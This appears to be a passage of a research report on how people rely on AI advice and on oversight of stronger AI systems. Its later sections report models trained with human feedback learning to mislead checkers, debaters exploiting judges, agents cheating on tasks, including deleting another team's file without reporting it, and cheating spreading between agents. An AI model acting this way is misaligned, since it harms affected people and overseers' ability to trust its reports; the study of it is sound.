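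People also need to see enough cases to encounter some errors. If an AI has an error rate of *e*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 50, about two thirds of users would see no errors in 20 cases (0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%). In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, students who had seen the AI make no errors were especially likely to accept its next wrong answer.

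Breast screening is an extreme case of rare errors and slow feedback. If about six women in every 1,000 have a cancer that screening could find, an AI that misses one cancer in ten will miss a cancer in about one of every 1,700 women screened. The radiologist may not learn of the miss until the woman develops symptoms. Trainers can plant errors so that people see more of them, but if people learn the AI's average error rate from the training cases, too many planted errors will teach them that the AI is worse than it is.

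Some jobs provide feedback on only one kind of mistake. A lender who follows an AI's advice to approve a loan eventually learns whether the borrower repays, but if she follows its advice to refuse one, she never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Her experience can teach her to distrust the AI's approvals but not its refusals, so she may become stricter with applicants without becoming a better judge of the AI's advice. A radiologist who calls a woman back for more tests soon learns whether the woman has cancer, but hears little about most of the women she clears.

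When work provides no feedback, an employer could mix in cases with known answers, or give feedback during training and hope its effects last. None of these experiments tested whether the effects last. Jones and colleagues' students had all five conversations in one session, and Shaw and Nave's participants had payment and feedback until the last puzzle. Stopping the payment and feedback halfway through would show whether people keep checking the chatbot's answers without them.

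## Explanations, confidence scores and forced pauses

Feedback shows people how good an AI's past answers were, but in many jobs it comes late or not at all. Designers can instead put an explanation, links to sources or a confidence score beside the AI's advice, or make people wait or think before accepting it. These interventions don't require training, but they can fail in the same way as training, by making people more or less likely to accept any advice, whether it is right or wrong.

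### Explanations that persuade

Researchers hoped that explanations would help people catch an AI's mistakes by exposing faulty reasoning. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations had improved results only in experiments where the AI alone was more accurate than both people working alone and people working with the AI. In that situation, anything that makes people accept more of the AI's advice will improve results, so the improvements are weak evidence that explanations help people catch mistakes.

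Bansal and colleagues used three datasets on which the AI was about as accurate as their participants. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not add to this gain. They made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses that fit this result. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The AI may still have helped, because people can improve with an AI's advice and still do worse than the AI alone. The other meta-analysis found that AI assistance improved people's performance but that explanations did not improve it further.

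Mishra and colleagues then tested whether a more detailed display would work better. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw photographs, a list of specifications and a verdict from GPT-5.1, which was right 75% of the time. Some people also saw two more verdicts, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the specifications. Others saw written explanations instead, and others saw both. The table includes d′ and the threshold c, calculated from the group averages.

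| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 0.30 | −0.31 | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 0.24 | −0.47 | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 0.33 | −0.42 | 63.9% |
| All verdicts with explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 0.38 | −0.56 | 66.9% |

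People with the richest display accepted more right advice than people who saw only the overall verdict, but they overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% of the time, compared with 43.8%). They made better decisions overall mainly because the AI was usually right. If it had been right half the time and people had accepted its advice at the same rates, the two groups would have been almost equally accurate, at 56.4% and 55.8%. Anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored 75%, well above the best group.

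The evidence that people caught fewer errors is weaker than the evidence that they accepted more right advice. The differences between the four groups in how often people overrode wrong advice could be due to chance. But with or without explanations, people who saw the separate verdicts overrode 35.8% of wrong advice, compared with 41.9% for people who didn't, a statistically significant difference. Explanations had no clear effect on this rate.

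When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but cut overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they disagreed, showing them had almost no effect. People apparently took agreement as a sign that the AI was right, but the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they could share mistakes. In a real system, disagreement might be a useful warning, and people who received feedback might learn to use it.

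### Explanations that make checking easier

Explanations can also reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with simulated AI advice and found that explanations helped when they made the answer easier to check. This could work in a maze because following a line through it takes much less effort than finding the way out, and a line that crosses a wall is plainly wrong. A written argument about the price of a car can't be checked this way, since it can sound reasonable whether or not the price is fair.

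An explanation can also expose an error by contradicting itself. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 Americans eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. The wrong answer was yes, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which means roughly half of the continent's people live in Brazil.

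Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions like this. People accepted the answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. The contradictions occurred by accident in particular questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions. None of the right answers came with a contradictory explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would also reject a right answer because of a careless slip in its explanation.

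Asking the chatbot for more explanation doesn't reliably help. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and then try again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling it that it was wrong. Participants changed their final answer in only three of 47 cases, and their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight. The Estonian lesson had advised pupils to question ChatGPT in a similar way.

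### Sources and evidence

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues also varied whether answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The answers supposedly came from an AI called Theta, and half of them were wrong. People could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Correct decisions |
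|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 51.5% |

The negative values of d′ mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers probably seemed more plausible.

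Explanations alone made people accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. Sources alone made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so they improved people's judgement rather than just making them more or less trusting. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in accepted wrong answers. Sources also made people more confident in their final decisions, even when the AI was wrong.

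The benefit was modest partly because people seldom read the sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. People who opened a source still accepted most of the AI's wrong answers, but they answered correctly 37.0% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. More careful people may have been more likely to open sources, so reading them may not explain the whole difference.

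The links were also better than those a chatbot might provide. They led to real, mostly accurate pages, so a careful reader could find that a wrong answer contradicted its own sources. Chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims, and a relevant page can make a wrong answer more convincing, as seemed to happen with the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study.

Putting the evidence on the same screen may lead more people to read it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to check, each with an AI's verdict and two short documents they could open with a click. For each claim, people could use the verdict or choose to do more research. Both documents were opened for every claim by 64% of participants, and only three people never opened any. Participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, for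 a d′ of about 1.0.

That is much better discrimination than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. Warren and colleagues had no group without evidence, and they designed the task to make people evaluate the AI, whereas in everyday use people usually just want an answer. The participants could also rely on the documents, because the instructions described them as reasonably reliable.

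With the evidence readily available, explanations made no significant difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts, but they did seem to replace some reading. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. Some participants treated statistics in the documents as a sign of credibility, though nothing on the screen identified who had produced them. Evidence can therefore persuade people for poor reasons too, and it helps most when they can judge its quality.

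### What a confidence score can do

A confidence score is an AI's estimate of the chance that its answer is right. Scores are well calibrated if they match how often the AI is right, so that about 70% of answers with a score of 70% are right. Calibrated reliance, by contrast, describes how people use the AI's advice.

A confidence score can be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose the chatbot in the bank-message example scores all 100 of its answers at 80% and gets 80 right. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help the woman find the 20 errors. Suppose instead it scores 60 answers at 95% and gets 57 of them right, and scores the other 40 at 57.5% and gets 23 right. These scores are equally well calibrated, but 17 of the 20 errors are now among the 40 answers with low scores.

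In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested how people respond to helpful and misleading confidence scores. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After answering alone, people saw a recommendation from a simulated AI, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could then change their answer. The AI solved about half the puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot study had solved about 26%.

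On eight puzzles, the label showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, and the AI's advice raised people's accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points. On seven others, the label was misleading, and accuracy rose by only two points. The AI was moderately confident about the remaining five.

Misleading confidence labels increased both kinds of mistake. People were more likely to abandon a correct answer for wrong advice when the AI was highly confident, and more likely to reject correct advice when it was only slightly confident. They also rated advice as more useful when the AI sounded sure, and how sure it sounded affected their ratings more than whether its confidence was justified.

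Fregosi and colleagues call the two sets of labels calibrated and miscalibrated, but calibration is normally a property of many scores together. Their experiment compares helpful labels with misleading ones from the same AI, not a well-calibrated AI with a badly calibrated one. Together, the high and low labels pointed the right way for eight puzzles and the wrong way for seven, which is hardly better than chance, but people still followed them.

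Everyone saw the same labels on the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of the gap between 20 points and two. No group worked without labels, so the experiment also can't show whether people would have done better without them. Behzad and colleagues' experiment on incomes did include a group that saw no confidence scores, and the scores seemed to help.

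### Telling people that an AI is overconfident

People who follow misleading scores may need to learn when not to trust them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this in two experiments with 126 people each. Participants judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's stated confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third.

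In the first experiment, people practised on ten photographs without learning the correct answers. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI noticed that its confidence was too low, and 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed that it was too high. Most people thought the scores were about right.

Before practising, people in the second experiment read whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, with an example of what that meant. They also got feedback after each practice photograph and learned the AI's overall accuracy at the end. About three quarters of those with a badly calibrated AI then recognised the problem.

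The table shows the results for the 30 photographs that followed, when nobody got feedback. Li and colleagues' misuse rate measures how often people relied on the AI when it was wrong, and the disuse rate measures how often people rejected the AI when it was right.

| AI's average confidence | Information and feedback in practice | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy from AI (percentage points) |
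|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | No | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 |
| 70% (about right) | No | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 |
| 70% (about right) | Yes | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | No | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 |

Learning that the AI was overconfident led people to adopt 46% of its advice instead of 70%. They followed less of its wrong advice but rejected more of its correct advice, and they gained about as much from its advice as before.

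People who learned that the AI was overconfident lost trust in its predictions as well as its scores, even though it was as accurate as before. They should have marked the scores down by about ten points and still treated a prediction scored at 90% as more likely to be right than one scored at 70%. Learning that the AI was *under*confident should have made people accept more of its advice, but it also lowered their trust and had no significant effect on how much advice they accepted.

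These comparisons are between two separate experiments, so the participants may have differed in other ways. The practice also combined a statement about the AI with feedback, and either could have produced the effects. Still, the well-calibrated AI produced the largest gains in both experiments, whether or not people learned anything about its scores. Li and colleagues conclude that the fundamental solution is for developers to fix the scores, but they also think people should know when scores are unreliable, provided they get help separating doubts about an AI's confidence from doubts about its predictions.

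### Pauses, hints and standing disclaimers

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can use the advice, without giving them extra information. For example, it may have them answer first or wait. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested it with AI suggestions about nutrition and found that it reduced over-reliance. Mishra and colleagues point out that it takes extra effort. A pause helps only if people can use the time, for example to work out the answer or look for a flaw.

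*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three interventions that create different amounts of friction. Its 400 American participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad.

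One group saw the advice unchanged. Another saw it with a standing disclaimer reminding them to verify the information because the AI might lack the full context. For a third group, red highlighting marked words the model had generated with less certainty. The last group saw the AI's reasoning without its answer and had to work out which answer it implied. The table covers LSAT answers where the AI disagreed with the person's first choice, with d′ and c calculated from the reported rates.

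| How the advice appeared | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Without the answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

Leaving out the answer and highlighting both clearly reduced over-reliance on these questions. They also seemed to make people reject right advice more often, though this could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved Bo and colleagues' measure of appropriate reliance, which divides the acceptance rate for right advice by the rate for wrong advice. This ratio can rise just because people become more cautious, but caution can't explain why the disclaimer group also accepted right advice slightly more often.

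That result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. It was barely statistically significant, it was one of many comparisons, and none of the interventions significantly changed how many of people's final answers to the LSAT questions were correct. The disclaimer also didn't significantly improve appropriate reliance in the jar task.

The jar task is a clear example of blanket aversion. When people saw the suggested number directly, they moved their estimates at least slightly towards it 91% of the time when the advice was good and 85% of the time when it was bad. When they had to calculate the number themselves, those rates fell to 67% and 57%. The d′ was almost the same in both conditions (0.30 and 0.26), but the threshold was much higher when people had to do the calculation. Many apparently decided that the advice wasn't worth the effort of working it out.

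The interventions had other drawbacks. In the jar task, people who had to calculate the answer spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they spent on their first estimate. All three interventions made people rate the advice as less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate. The disclaimer added the least time but had the best results on the LSAT questions, so taking longer did not guarantee better decisions.

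A disclaimer may also lose its effect as people get used to it. Participants in this experiment saw it at most four times, whereas chatbot users may see the same line every day. Bo and colleagues suggest varying the wording or showing it only when errors are especially likely. All the groups had to answer before seeing the advice, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing. People who go straight to a chatbot may therefore rely on it more than even the group with unchanged advice did.

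### Matching the intervention to people's trust

An intervention that only moves the threshold can still help if it moves people away from an extreme. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried this by changing the AI's behaviour as people's trust rose and fell. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI, learned the correct answer after each one and rated their trust in the AI out of 10.

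The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The researchers therefore showed an explanation supporting the AI's answer only when trust fell below five, or reasons the answer might be wrong only when trust rose above eight.

When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and on how well the AI's confidence matched its accuracy. When trust was high, reasons for doubt reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Accuracy improved in both cases. Showing the same material all the time was less effective, and constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate than they were with none.

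Srinivasan and Thomason also tested pauses on the science questions. When trust was high, people had to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before they could make a final decision. This reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, people instead waited ten seconds before seeing the advice, with a message saying that the AI was thinking. This didn't help. A likely reason is that they had no advice to examine while they waited.

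The researchers measured the overall effect by adding the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance. This total can fall when people with a very high or very low threshold for accepting advice move towards the middle. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that they have become better at telling right advice from wrong. The experiments also had only 20 or 30 people per group, and the people who reached moments of low or high trust may have differed between groups.

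The method would be hard to use outside an experiment, because people had to report their trust after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from behaviour instead, but couldn't infer it accurately. A designer who doesn't know how much someone trusts the AI could easily lower trust that is already too low or raise trust that is already too high. General reminders that AI makes mistakes have the same problem, since they reach people who already reject too much advice as well as those who accept too much.

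### Information about the case, or a cheaper check

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people handle wrong answers from chatbots and similar systems. They found that features that make checking easier, such as sources and noticeable contradictions, had more reliable effects, while general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study they describe, a standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

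The earlier rule for when checking is worthwhile helps to explain this pattern. Evidence on the same screen makes checking easier, and a good confidence score shows how likely an error is in a particular case, whereas a general warning does neither.

Suppose the woman has time to check 40 of the chatbot's 100 answers, and always spots the error when she checks a wrong one. If she knows only that the chatbot is wrong one time in five, she has to pick the 40 at random. She will catch about eight errors and finish with about 88 correct answers. If she has the more informative scores described above, she can check the 40 answers with low scores, catch 17 errors and finish with 97 correct answers.

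Information about a case helps only if it bears on whether the advice is right. The used-car study was designed so that agreement between the verdicts did not. Bo and colleagues' red highlighting showed where the model's choice of the next word was uncertain, which doesn't mean the answer was uncertain. A true sentence can contain an uncertain choice between two synonyms. The disclaimer doesn't fit this pattern, because it helped on the LSAT questions without giving information about any particular question. People may have responded by rereading the argument, which was a check they could make on the spot, or the result may have been due to chance.

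Neither approach protects people when an AI is confidently wrong about something they can't check. A high confidence score gives them a reason to accept the error, and a source they can't evaluate may do the same.

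## Overseeing systems that are better than their overseers

When an AI is better at a task than the person checking its work, that person won't be able to recognise many of its errors. Researchers call the supervision of such systems scalable oversight. How much overseers should doubt the AI depends largely on how often it is right and how much harm its errors do.

### Doubt costs more as the AI improves

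In the bank-message example, blanket doubt lowered the woman's score when the chatbot was right 80% of the time. The table shows what would happen with a worse or better chatbot if she accepted the same percentages of right and wrong answers as before.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Accepting everything | Before the course | Blanket doubt | Better discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 65 | about 69 | 80 |
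| 80% | 80 | 80 | about 73 | 86 |
| 95% | 95 | 87.5 | about 74 | 89 |

Blanket doubt helps her with the worst chatbot because half of the answers she becomes more likely to reject are wrong. The benefit disappears once the chatbot is right about 61% of the time. When it is right 95% of the time, doubt leaves her with 13 fewer correct answers.

With the best chatbot, she would score highest by accepting every answer. Even after the course that taught her to check senders and links, she would score six answers lower than that, because she still rejects a tenth of the right answers, of which there are now 95. In practice she might accept more as she noticed the improvement, but the feedback experiments suggest that people revise their opinion of an AI too slowly.

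### How much evidence advice needs

Signal detection theory gives a rule for where she should set her threshold. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy on this kind of case, and let *K* be how bad it is to accept wrong advice compared with rejecting right advice. The evidence ratio is how much more likely she would be to see the evidence in front of her if the advice were right than if it were wrong. If a familiar sender's address accompanies 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, seeing one gives a ratio of 3. She should accept the advice when

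evidence ratio > *K*(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

The rule follows from the odds that the advice is right, which are *p* to 1 − *p* before she looks at the evidence. Multiplying these by the evidence's likelihood ratio gives the updated odds, and accepting the advice is the better choice if they are greater than *K*.

If both mistakes are equally bad and the AI is right half the time, the threshold is 1, so she should accept advice only if the evidence favours it. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the threshold falls to 1/19, so she should accept advice even when the evidence is somewhat against it. She should reject it only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely if the advice is wrong as if it is right. She needs evidence in favour of this AI's advice only once *K* reaches 19.

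Some errors are that bad. A bank customer who trusts a fraudulent message may lose her savings, while one who ignores a genuine message may only have to phone the bank. If accepting a wrong answer causes 50 units of harm and rejecting a right one causes one unit, accepting everything from the 95% chatbot causes 250 units over 100 messages. The woman causes about 160 before the course and 114 with blanket doubt, even though doubt gives her fewer correct answers. Better discrimination reduces the harm most, to about 85.

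So rare, severe errors can justify doubt that lowers average accuracy. In this example, blanket doubt becomes worthwhile with the 95% chatbot once *K* reaches about 12. But the harm from an error also depends on what the AI recommends. The woman may lose her savings if the chatbot wrongly calls a message genuine, but she loses little if it wrongly calls one a fraud. She should therefore demand more evidence before accepting "genuine" than before accepting "fraud". A lesson that makes her doubt both equally would direct much of her caution at "fraud" verdicts, where errors do little harm.

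### Errors that are rarer and harder to recognise

Better discrimination also helps less as the AI improves. If the woman had the better discrimination from the table and set her threshold by the rule, treating both mistakes as equally bad, she would get about 87 messages right with the 80% chatbot, seven more than by accepting everything. With the 95% chatbot she would get between 95 and 96 right, a gain of less than one.

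This calculation assumes that she stays equally good at spotting errors, which is optimistic. As developers fix an AI's obvious mistakes, the ones that remain are likely to be harder to see. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models write invented facts in the same fluent and often confident language as true ones, so tone is little help in spotting them.

Training an AI to please people can make this worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method, people rate an AI's answers and developers train it to produce answers that would get high ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects the people who check the answers. The study used two small language models, far weaker than current systems.

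In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether a model had chosen the correct answer, out of two, to a question about a long passage. They could read the passage and the model's argument for its answer. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with ratings of similar answers and once with general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site.

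| Task and training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved, before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, after RLHF | Wrong judgements, before RLHF | Wrong judgements, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task ratings | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

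The models barely improved, so nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. If people had only become more trusting, they would have approved more of the right outputs too. These results therefore suggest that people got worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

People used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the change. But the errors had become harder to spot. Before RLHF, the question-answering model sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended up defending the other, which exposed its errors. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. The later programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the programmers wrote.

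In the programming experiment, the model misled people because it had learned to pass the checks they actually make. Wen and colleagues had found that people usually try a few easy tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest. When they rewarded correctness instead, the model misled people far less often. An overseer who has learned the typical signs of a bad program may therefore do worse once developers have trained a model on the approval of people who look for those signs.

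### How often can a weaker overseer help?

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where people do better than an AI. They compared GPT-5-mini with people recruited online on questions about general knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. The AI answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, while the majority answer among the people who tried each question was correct for 49.9%. The people were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the reverse was at least three times as common.

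Someone who always knew whether to believe the AI or the people could have raised accuracy from 68.9% to about 78%. The researchers used the people's answer when the AI's confidence was low, which raised accuracy only to 69.3%. The method gained so little because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on the questions where the AI was least confident. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. People mostly improved by learning more from the AI's good answers rather than by catching more of its errors.

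Sending difficult cases to people worked better in a study at Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI with a search engine check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least sure, it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3%. Using people's judgements for only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

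People can therefore use an informative confidence score to find cases where a generally weaker overseer is the better judge, as well as to decide which answers to check.

In some tasks, people would do better to leave the cases where the AI is confident to the AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid people to judge whether statements were true, showing them an AI's estimate of the probability that each one was. When the AI was confident, people who saw its estimate were less accurate than the AI alone. The researchers attribute this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own information, not to distrust of the AI. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones. Teaching these people to doubt the AI would have made them underuse its estimates even more.

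### AI debates, critiques and evidence

Another approach is to use AI to help people judge AI. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Proponents hope that an overseer who couldn't, without help, find a flaw in one system's argument will recognise it when the other system points it out.

Debate also deals with blanket doubt in a way that a warning can't. Someone who distrusts all AI can reject a single adviser's answer, but in a debate between two AIs, rejecting one side means accepting the other. So her general willingness to accept AI advice matters much less than her ability to tell which argument is better.

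Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which may be wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those who started with mainstream scientific views, debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while the single adviser lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%. The groups started almost level, so the 15-point gap afterwards is good evidence that hearing the other side protected people from being talked out of correct beliefs. The advantage was smaller for people who started sceptical of the scientific consensus.

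*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. People chose between two statements before and after reading the arguments. The debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy stayed roughly the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

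These gains are less impressive than they look. People were choosing between two statements, so guessing would be right half the time, and those who had read a debate did only moderately better than that. They also started ten points below the people with a single adviser, and a group that starts unusually low tends to improve somewhat anyway.

Combining several people's judgements helped more. When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes, giving more weight to confident people, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before reading a debate to 65.3% after. Letting people discuss the debate before deciding did not improve accuracy further.

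Earlier experiments described by Carro and colleagues suggest that debate is most useful when the debaters can see a text that the judge can't. Results were inconsistent when the debaters had no such advantage. Carro and colleagues also cite work in which researchers trained debaters with a weaker AI as the judge. The debaters got better at answering mathematics problems, but they also learned to exploit the judge. Debate may therefore have the same problem as Wen and colleagues' models if developers reward debaters for winning.

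Critiques, in which an AI points out flaws in another's work, also have a mixed record. Jain and colleagues describe research on CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that finds mistakes in code. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

Jain and colleagues had more success when they showed people only the evidence. They gave people different parts of the AI's work on the 280 uncertain sentences. When people saw its verdicts, explanations and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only search results and quotations, they did better on the sentences the AI had judged correctly and no worse on those it had got wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which implies that people with the evidence judged about 85% of the uncertain sentences correctly, up from 71%.

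A study of court work also found that people could improve on a stronger AI. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that helped people check the legal requirements for default judgments, which courts can give when a defendant doesn't respond. The AI alone did better than unassisted people on every requirement, but people working with it generally did better than either. They caught most of its mistakes and gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost by following wrong ones. Breaking the decision into separate requirements may have made each recommendation easier to check.

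### One level of doubt can't fit every system

The threshold rule depends on how often a particular system fails, and systems differ widely. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, measures how often AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves) cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here means getting a good result by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

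The table shows some of the results published in December 2026 on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The last column applies the threshold rule, where *K* is how bad it is to accept work from an agent that cheated compared with rejecting honest work.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated | *K* at which its work needs evidence in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 124 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | about 23 |
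| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 11.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | about 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | about 0.6 |

Someone who thinks accepting cheated work is ten times as bad as rejecting honest work should accept Astra's work unless something looks clearly wrong. She should accept work from Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash only with good evidence that it is honest. Teaching her only that "AI agents sometimes cheat" would make her too suspicious of one model or too trusting of another. Knowing the developer isn't enough either, because Google makes both Gemini models in the table.

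These rates are too uncertain to use as exact settings. Faisal reports a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, so its value in the last column could be anywhere from about 82 down to 12. The ranking also changes with the type of failure. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the AI reads.

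Measured rates can also be too low. The UK AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own tests, and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute warns that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect. A falling rate of detected cheating could then mean that models cheat less or that they hide it better.

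The same model can also behave differently in different conditions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An overseer who judges an agent by how it works alone may badly overestimate its reliability in a team.

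### What EU law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or rank job applicants. Among other things, the design must enable overseers to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. It must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

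Article 26 adds that organisations using high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 4, in its original form, which applied from February 2025, requires providers and organisations using any AI system to do their best to ensure that their staff have sufficient AI literacy. The Act defines literacy to include awareness of AI's opportunities as well as its risks, so a course that teaches only doubt would leave out part of it.

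In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing both sets of duties. Under the proposal, the Commission and member states would encourage AI literacy, replacing the direct duty on companies. The proposal would also postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to start applying in August 2026. Employers should therefore check the version in force rather than rely on the 2024 text.

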